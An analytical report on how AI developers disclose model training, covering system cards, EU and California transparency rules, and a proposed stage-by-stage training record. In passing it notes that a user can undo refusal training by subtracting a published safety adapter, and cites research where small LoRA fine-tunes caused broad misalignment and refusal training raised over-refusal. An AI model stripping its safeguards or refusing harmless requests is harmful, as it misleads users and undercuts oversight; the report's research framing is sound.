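OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents called system cards with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but its section on training data and process fits on one page. Most of that page is about web crawling and data cleaning. Anthropic covers everything after pretraining in one sentence, which mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at making the model follow the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave.

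That sentence omits the number of stages, their order, their objectives and the update method. Later chapters add a little more detail. The alignment chapter, for example, discusses the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning environments, so reinforcement learning was evidently part of the training. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of that version's system card and those of earlier cards.

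OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is slightly more specific. In the training section, OpenAI explains that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer. Elsewhere it mentions alignment work on the pretraining data, adversarial training against an automated attacker, and safety training for users under 18 as part of post-training. Together, these remarks give a partial list of what the training included, but not the sequence of stages. Ai2's card for Olmo 3 Think is much shorter but matches every post-training dataset to its stage.

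Both companies devote most of their cards to test results. This is sensible, because a customer who wants to know whether a model refuses too much learns more from an over-refusal test than from the name of the update method. But each test result describes one checkpoint, which may not be the one customers are using.

### Tested and released checkpoints

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that its results come from the final snapshots of the two models unless otherwise specified. The models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so both sets of results come from the same weights. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the later pair.) However, Anthropic ran its test of automated influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" version and gave some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training. Those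 versions presumably have different weights from the released model.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in this card and in that model's own card may therefore belong to different checkpoints. OpenAI also ran several safety tests without the classifiers and other system-level protections that customers get, to measure the model itself.

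Outside testers usually see a model before it is finished, and it can change before release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes one such case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026. With the system-level classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio received the launch-candidate versions on 6 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

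In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the highlights of the system card that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. OpenAI could have done this with more training or with new instructions in the prompt. If either change involved training, it was a late safety stage, where full fine-tuning and LoRA have had different side effects in open models. A customer would want to know whether OpenAI repeated its tests of reasoning and over-refusal afterwards.

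SecureBio's account also shows how loosely people use the word "checkpoint". SecureBio describes its variants as having the same underlying checkpoint, yet one lacked even the model-level safeguards. If OpenAI trains those safeguards into the weights, the variants can't all have the same weights, though they could share a parent checkpoint.

The weights in use can depend on the request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's help with building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the original system card, which listed the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". LoRA is a type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, while steering vectors are numbers added to a model's internal activity. The model didn't notify users of the restriction, which Anthropic later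 modified. If Anthropic used adapters, scores from the ordinary model wouldn't have described the answers that affected users received.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that covers descriptions of training. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It requires a provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

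Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover, among other things, the design of the training process, including "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

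LoRA is plainly a technique and an adaptation, so a thorough provider would mention it. But the annex never refers to which weights a stage changed, and the official Model Documentation Form makes this easy to omit. The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. It has a field for the main stages of training, with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word, and then trains on human preferences for ten passes through the data. It names the optimizer, Adam, but doesn't state whether the preference training changed every weight, so a provider could follow the sample closely and leave that out too.

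The form also specifies who gets each answer. Providers give some answers to companies that build on the model, and others only to regulators. The European Commission's AI Office has to request the regulators' answers, and national authorities go through that office. Together with the public summary, the rules produce this division:

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is a fine-tune of an earlier one | Everyone, in the public summary |
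| Main types and sources of training data | Everyone, in the public summary |
| Training stages, techniques and design choices | Regulators, on request |
| Amount of training compute | Regulators, on request |
| Update method of each stage | Nobody, unless the provider includes it under techniques |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of the public part. Under "Model dependencies", OpenAI states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Nine months earlier, OpenAI had received no credit for the same item in the transparency index, which assessed o3. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this for Astra because the field was required, whereas the index was voluntary, although the two concern different models.

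OpenAI adds that its data disclosures cover all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The Commission, in its July 2025 guidelines, treats a lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Legally, one "model" can therefore be a long series of checkpoints, and a provider can fine-tune and release several of them without describing each one separately.

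The summary is also too coarse to reveal much about alignment data. For text, OpenAI selected the largest size category, more than 10 trillion tokens. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, and states that specialised models may have generated examples for safety, reasoning and other purposes. It doesn't link any data to a training stage. Huang and colleagues halved a model's reasoning score by training it on only 1,000 refusal examples, and a dataset that small would not be visible in these categories.

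OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for collecting data and released the model on 3 September, so at least some training probably took place in the four weeks before release.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

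### The exemption for open models

Providers of some open models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, or models whose licence restricts companies above a certain number of users. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

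The exemption rewards openness and spares small projects a lot of paperwork, but published weights don't include a training history. Developers fine-tune, merge and re-release other developers' open models more often than closed ones, and even the AI Office can't rely on Article 53 to obtain a description of an exempt model's training stages.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could become a provider itself, with its own duties under Article 53. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider then has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

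Olmo 3 7B shows how high that bar is. Full training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and LoRA at low rank, which needs about two thirds as much arithmetic, takes about four. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-context extension together used 6.08 trillion tokens, so they required roughly

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (6.08\times10^{12}) \approx 2.6\times10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

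A third of this is about $8.5\times10^{22}$. Now suppose a company trains an adapter on 100 million tokens, about as many as one pass through the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues used:

$$4 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 2.8\times10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run uses about 1/30,000 of the compute that would make the company a provider. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the adapter on roughly three trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning on the run's original data would take $4.2\times10^{18}$ FLOP, still only 1/20,000 of the threshold.

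Often the company won't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model. The example uses less than one ten-thousandth of even the lower threshold.

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code dataset contains at most about 6 million tokens, and an adapter run of that size on Olmo 3 7B would use about 500,000 times less compute than the Commission's threshold. In their experiments on a larger model, that much data produced broad misalignment with LoRA but almost none with full fine-tuning. Under the Commission's test, the two runs would be nearly identical, and the developer would not have to document either of them.

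Still, a compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, while a test based on behaviour would require agreement on which behaviours count. Taraghi and colleagues found nearly 50,000 adapters with readable settings on Hugging Face alone, and a formal filing for each would overwhelm hobbyists and regulators. A line in the model card is probably a better way to disclose small modifications.

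### California's rules

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 overlap with EU law. AB 2013, which covers training data, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including their sources, their size and whether they contain synthetic data. It has no compute threshold, and it applies to updates, including fine-tuning, that materially change how a system works. A LoRA run far too small to trigger EU requirements could therefore require a published data summary in California. That summary doesn't have to describe the training stages or update methods.

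The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When developers release such a model, they must publish a report that covers its uses and restrictions and, for the largest companies, its catastrophic risks. The report does not have to describe how the developer trained the model.

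### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their training secret. A laboratory may pay for many failed runs before it finds a reward or data mixture that works, and a competitor who reads the method can copy it without that expense. Other groups began trying to reproduce R1's training within weeks of DeepSeek describing it in January 2025. Details of safety training could show attackers which jailbreaks the developer had covered. Data disclosures also carry legal risk, and Wan and colleagues point to a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's data law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

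These arguments are much weaker for the update method than for data and rewards. Full fine-tuning and LoRA are both public techniques, and a competitor can't learn anything about the preference pairs from an entry like "DPO, full". A laboratory that found LoRA good enough for its reinforcement learning might lose a small cost advantage by disclosing it, but Thinking Machines has already published that result. Attackers also gain little, because they can't access a closed model's weights and can already examine an open model's.

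A more serious objection is that most customers of a closed model don't need the information, because they can test the behaviour they care about. This is largely true of people who only chat with the model, but less true of researchers and of customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service. For example, the published accounts of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o omit the update method, which makes them hard to compare with results on open models.

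IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could do so without harming their business. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may expect thorough documentation. Wan and colleagues also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) came in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. They don't expect market pressure alone to bring more disclosure on the topics companies are most secretive about, such as training data and compute.

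The EU lets regulators see the training process under a duty of confidentiality, which protects trade secrets while allowing the AI Office to investigate when something goes wrong. Companies that build on a model don't receive the part of the form that describes this process, although they have to choose a checkpoint and may want to fine-tune it further. A provider could give them the objective and update method of each training stage in a few lines, without disclosing the data mixture or the rewards.

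## What a stage-by-stage training record should contain

To interpret a checkpoint, a reader needs an entry for every stage that changed its weights. Each entry should describe the starting checkpoint, the training and the change in behaviour. Developers of fully open models already publish most of this, although their lists of settings tend to omit the update method.

### A worked example

The record below is hypothetical, including its datasets and scores. In it, a developer fully fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter base model twice, uses a rank-1 adapter to train it to refuse harmful requests, merges the adapter into the model, and rounds the merged weights to four bits. The rounding has its own entry because it changes the weights, even though it isn't a training stage.

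Each checkpoint has a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. A developer can replace a model's weights and keep its name, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. The table shows only the first four characters of each hash.

| Field | 1. SFT | 2. DPO | 3. Refusal training | 4. Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checkpoint | Example-8B, 3f9a | Example-SFT, b27e | Example-DPO, 51dc | Example-Safe, e5c8 |
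| Output checkpoint | Example-SFT, b27e | Example-DPO, 51dc | Example-Safe, e5c8 | Example-Safe-4bit, 09b1 |
| Dataset | 960,000 conversations | 256,000 pairs | 3,200 harmful and 3,200 harmless requests | None |
| Datasheet | Chat-Mix 3 | Pairs 2 | Refuse 1 | None |
| Objective | SFT | DPO | SFT | None |
| Update method | Full | Full | LoRA | Rounding |
| Rank | – | – | 1 | – |
| Scaling factor $\alpha/r$ | – | – | 2 | – |
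| Target modules | – | – | MLP, all layers | – |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 | – |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW | – |
| Steps × batch size | 15,000 × 128 | 2,000 × 128 | 1,000 × 32 | – |
| Merging | – | – | Merged; adapter also published, 77d0 | – |
| Training precision | bf16 mixed | bf16 mixed | bf16 mixed | – |
| Saved precision | bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 4-bit |
| Harmful answers | 38% → 12% | 12% → 15% | 15% → 3% | 3% → 4% |
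| Harmless requests refused | 1% → 5% | 5% → 4% | 4% → 9% | 9% → 9% |
| Mathematics score | 22% → 41% | 41% → 48% | 48% → 47% | 47% → 45% |

According to the record, quantization accounts for two of the three points lost in mathematics between the DPO checkpoint (48%) and the final model (45%), so a user with enough memory could recover them by running the 16-bit version. A reader who saw only those two scores might blame the refusal training for the loss. The record also shows that refusal training more than doubled the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

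### Which fields matter most

A field is essential if a reader could seriously misjudge the checkpoint without it. A field is useful if it helps a reader explain a surprising result or plan further training. The rest matter only to someone who wants to repeat the run exactly.

| Field | Priority | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and hashes | Essential | Subtracting the wrong base can make LoRA look like full fine-tuning |
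| Dataset and datasheet | Essential | Xie and colleagues cut the safety tax from 39 points to 9 by rephrasing the refusals |
| Objective | Essential | With LoRA, Mou and colleagues cut jailbreak success from 40% to 8% using SFT, but only to 29% using DPO |
| Update method | Essential | Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning reduced reasoning more than LoRA on the same refusal data |
| Learning rate | Essential | Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates caused more forgetting at equal training loss |
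| Steps and batch size | Essential | Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness rise and then fall over five passes |
| Merging | Essential | A user can simply leave out a safety adapter that comes as a separate file |
| Scores before and after | Essential | Even harmless training data can weaken refusals |
| Rank | Useful | Drake and Eberstadt got 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1 and 1.3% at rank 64, but on one model |
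| Scaling factor | Useful | Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it affected forgetting at equal accuracy |
| Target modules | Useful | Thinking Machines got better results from MLP adapters than from attention adapters of similar size |
| Optimizer | Useful | *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports more forgetting when it doesn't match the one from pretraining |
| Saved precision | Useful | Rounding to four bits can change the weights more than fine-tuning did |
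| Training precision, seed, software version | Exact reproduction | They can shift scores between otherwise identical runs |

The learning rate matters as much as the update method because several apparent differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning shrank or disappeared at better-chosen rates. A reader who knows the method but not the rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The last row can occasionally matter more than its ranking suggests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. When the team repeated SFT with different random seeds, the 8B model's average score varied by only 0.3 points, but the 70B model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A record should therefore state how many runs are behind each score.

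They also traced a gap between models trained in different software to the way the programs averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token refusal and a 990-token explanation. If the program averages over all 1,000 tokens, the refusal gets 1% of the weight. If it processes the two examples separately to save memory and then averages the results, the refusal gets half. A developer who mixes short refusals with long answers should record which calculation the software uses.

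Each safety score should be recorded with the test prompts, the judge, the sampling temperature and the number of runs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the original experiments for SafeLoRA with those for SaLoRA, another method for preserving safety. The experiments used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of training passes, harmful questions and judges, so their results can't establish which method works better. A capability score should accompany every safety score, because judges can misread incoherent answers.

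Much of this record follows existing norms. Model cards and datasheets cover the data, the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers stages and objectives, and the GEM template covers the main training settings. Hashes are standard practice in software distribution.

Four recommendations are inferences from the experiments: naming the update method of every stage, keeping an adapter's settings on record after merging it, testing safety and capability after each stage, and treating the learning rate as essential information. The experiments show that these training choices can change a model's behaviour, but they didn't test whether people choose better models when they have such a record.

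### Two checkpoints with the same description

Suppose the developer makes a second version of Example-Safe. It starts from the same DPO checkpoint and uses the same 6,400 requests, objective and number of steps, but it uses full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000005 instead of an adapter. An ordinary model card could describe both versions as "Example-8B with SFT, DPO and refusal training, bf16".

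Someone considering the LoRA version could ask:

- Is a rank-1 adapter enough for this policy, which needs more judgement than a stock refusal?
- Will the user merge another adapter on top, and so risk the build-up of forgetting that Shuttleworth and colleagues saw in a small model?
- Can the user undo the refusal training by subtracting the published adapter?

The fully fine-tuned version raises different questions:

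- How much mathematical and programming ability did the model lose, and how much of the apparent loss is misplaced refusal?
- Did the developer try a lower learning rate, which might have preserved more of that ability?
- Is the DPO checkpoint still available, for a user who wants to undo the refusal training?

Ai2 has released two models that differ only in the length of their last training stage. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The two models share a base model, all their post-training datasets and the same sequence of stages (SFT, DPO, RLVR).

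| Test | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Ai2 gave the models different version numbers, so nobody should confuse them. But a card that listed only the stages, objectives and datasets would not show that the models differed by 15 points in safety, or that the safer model did worse on general chat.

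### What fully open releases publish

Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, a 2026 model from the chipmaker AMD, show that developers can document training at this level.

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | SFT, DPO and final | Every stage, with intermediate ones | Every major stage |
| Data | Post-training | All stages | All stages |
| Settings and code | Yes | Yes, with training logs | Yes |
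| Safety scores by stage | Yes | Yes, in post-training | No |
| Main gap | Meta's pretraining data | Update method and optimizer not in the SFT and DPO settings | Update method not in the settings |

The missing update methods are a small gap in such thorough releases. A reader could guess from the 256 GPUs Ai2 needed for SFT on the 32B model that it used full fine-tuning, and could check the published code. But listing the update method with the other settings would make this unnecessary.

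Safety scores for each stage are useful because the same sequence of objectives can lower safety in one model and raise it in another. Lambert and colleagues report that the safety score of the 8B Tülu 3 fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, while its overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1. Ettinger and colleagues report that the safety score of Olmo 3 Think 7B rose through the same three stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7.

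Other developers have built on these releases. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) applied the Tülu 3 preference data and DPO settings to a different base model. AMD used Ai2's preference data for Instella-MoE, and DPO on these data lowered the model's IFEval score from 81.5 to 77.1. In the same tests, Olmo 3 Think 7B fell from 81.9 to 77.3. Such similar drops in two very different models suggest that the cause is the preference data or the DPO recipe. The drops are not visible in the final models' scores, because reinforcement learning and distillation later raised both scores again.

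These releases also show that a training record sometimes needs more than a simple chain of stages. The SFT checkpoint for Olmo 3 Think 32B is an average of two runs with different learning rates, so it has two parent checkpoints. For Instella-MoE, AMD first used reinforcement learning to produce a model specialized in following instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 73.2 to 65.2.

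AMD then went back to the DPO checkpoint and trained it to imitate the specialist on instruction-following prompts and the original DPO model on everything else. The resulting model scored 83.7 and 73.4. The released weights were trained directly from the DPO checkpoint, although "SFT, DPO, RL" suggests that they went through the first reinforcement learning run. The specialist isn't in AMD's list of released checkpoints. A record therefore needs fields for several input checkpoints and for any teacher models.

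The record also needs a space for notes, since some important details are ones that few people designing a standard form would think to ask about. One example comes from Instella-MoE, which has 64 small networks, called experts, in most of its layers, and a router that picks six of them for each token. During pretraining, an extra mechanism spreads the work evenly among the experts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* compares two DPO runs that were identical except for this mechanism. The router's first choice of expert changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on and 5% with it off. AMD had also found that ordinary DPO, with the mechanism on, made the model less accurate than it was after SFT.

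### Burden on small developers

Most of the record takes little work to produce because the training program already has the learning rate, optimizer, number of steps and update method. It could write these to a file along with the hashes. The developer would only have to describe the data and run the tests.

Testing is the part of the record that takes the most compute. Ettinger and colleagues spent between 10% and 20% of their compute on evaluation while they developed the recipe for the 7B model. But the scores after one stage are also the scores before the next, so the four steps in the example require testing five checkpoints rather than eight. A hobbyist who trains one adapter on a well-documented model may need to test only the result, if scores on the same tests are available for the original model.

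A short record with gaps is better than none, as long as the gaps are marked. "Not tested" should be an acceptable entry, and so should "withheld" for confidential data.

Better tools could help people write the parts of the record that software can't fill in automatically. Bhat and colleagues tested their documentation tool, DocML, with 16 people and found that it encouraged better habits in writing and managing model cards. However, a laboratory session can't show whether people would keep their records up to date for years.

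### Stale and false records

Bhat and colleagues cite a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations in which incomplete and outdated documents were a major concern. Models also change after testing. Ettinger and colleagues note that their scores for K2 V2, another open model, come from an updated checkpoint that appeared online in January 2026.

Hashes make this kind of mismatch easy to detect, because the recorded hash no longer matches the file if the developer replaces the weights without updating the record. There will be some false alarms, since saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash. The developer should add new entries for later stages and leave the old ones unchanged, so that the record still describes earlier checkpoints correctly.

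A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer described the training truthfully. Readers can check some claims by subtracting one checkpoint from the next, and others with arithmetic. In the example, 15,000 steps of 128 conversations make 1.92 million conversations, exactly two passes through the dataset. But no simple check can confirm the learning rate or show that the developer used the named dataset. When Bhat and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the site didn't check the content of cards at publication, so readers should treat an unchecked record as the developer's own account.

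### Reading a method as a guarantee

LoRA produced more misalignment than full fine-tuning when Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, so the evidence doesn't support treating "LoRA" as a safety label. Some users may start to do so if developers routinely name the update method. Even a correct description of the method leaves much unexplained, as the 15-point gap between the two Olmo models shows.

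The entry should list the update method next to the test results, and the method should be kept out of badges and search filters. The entry should prompt users to test borderline requests if the model has a merged refusal adapter, and to check mathematics and programming if it was fully fine-tuned. If the developer hasn't run those tests, the entry should mark them "not tested" in the same table as the method.
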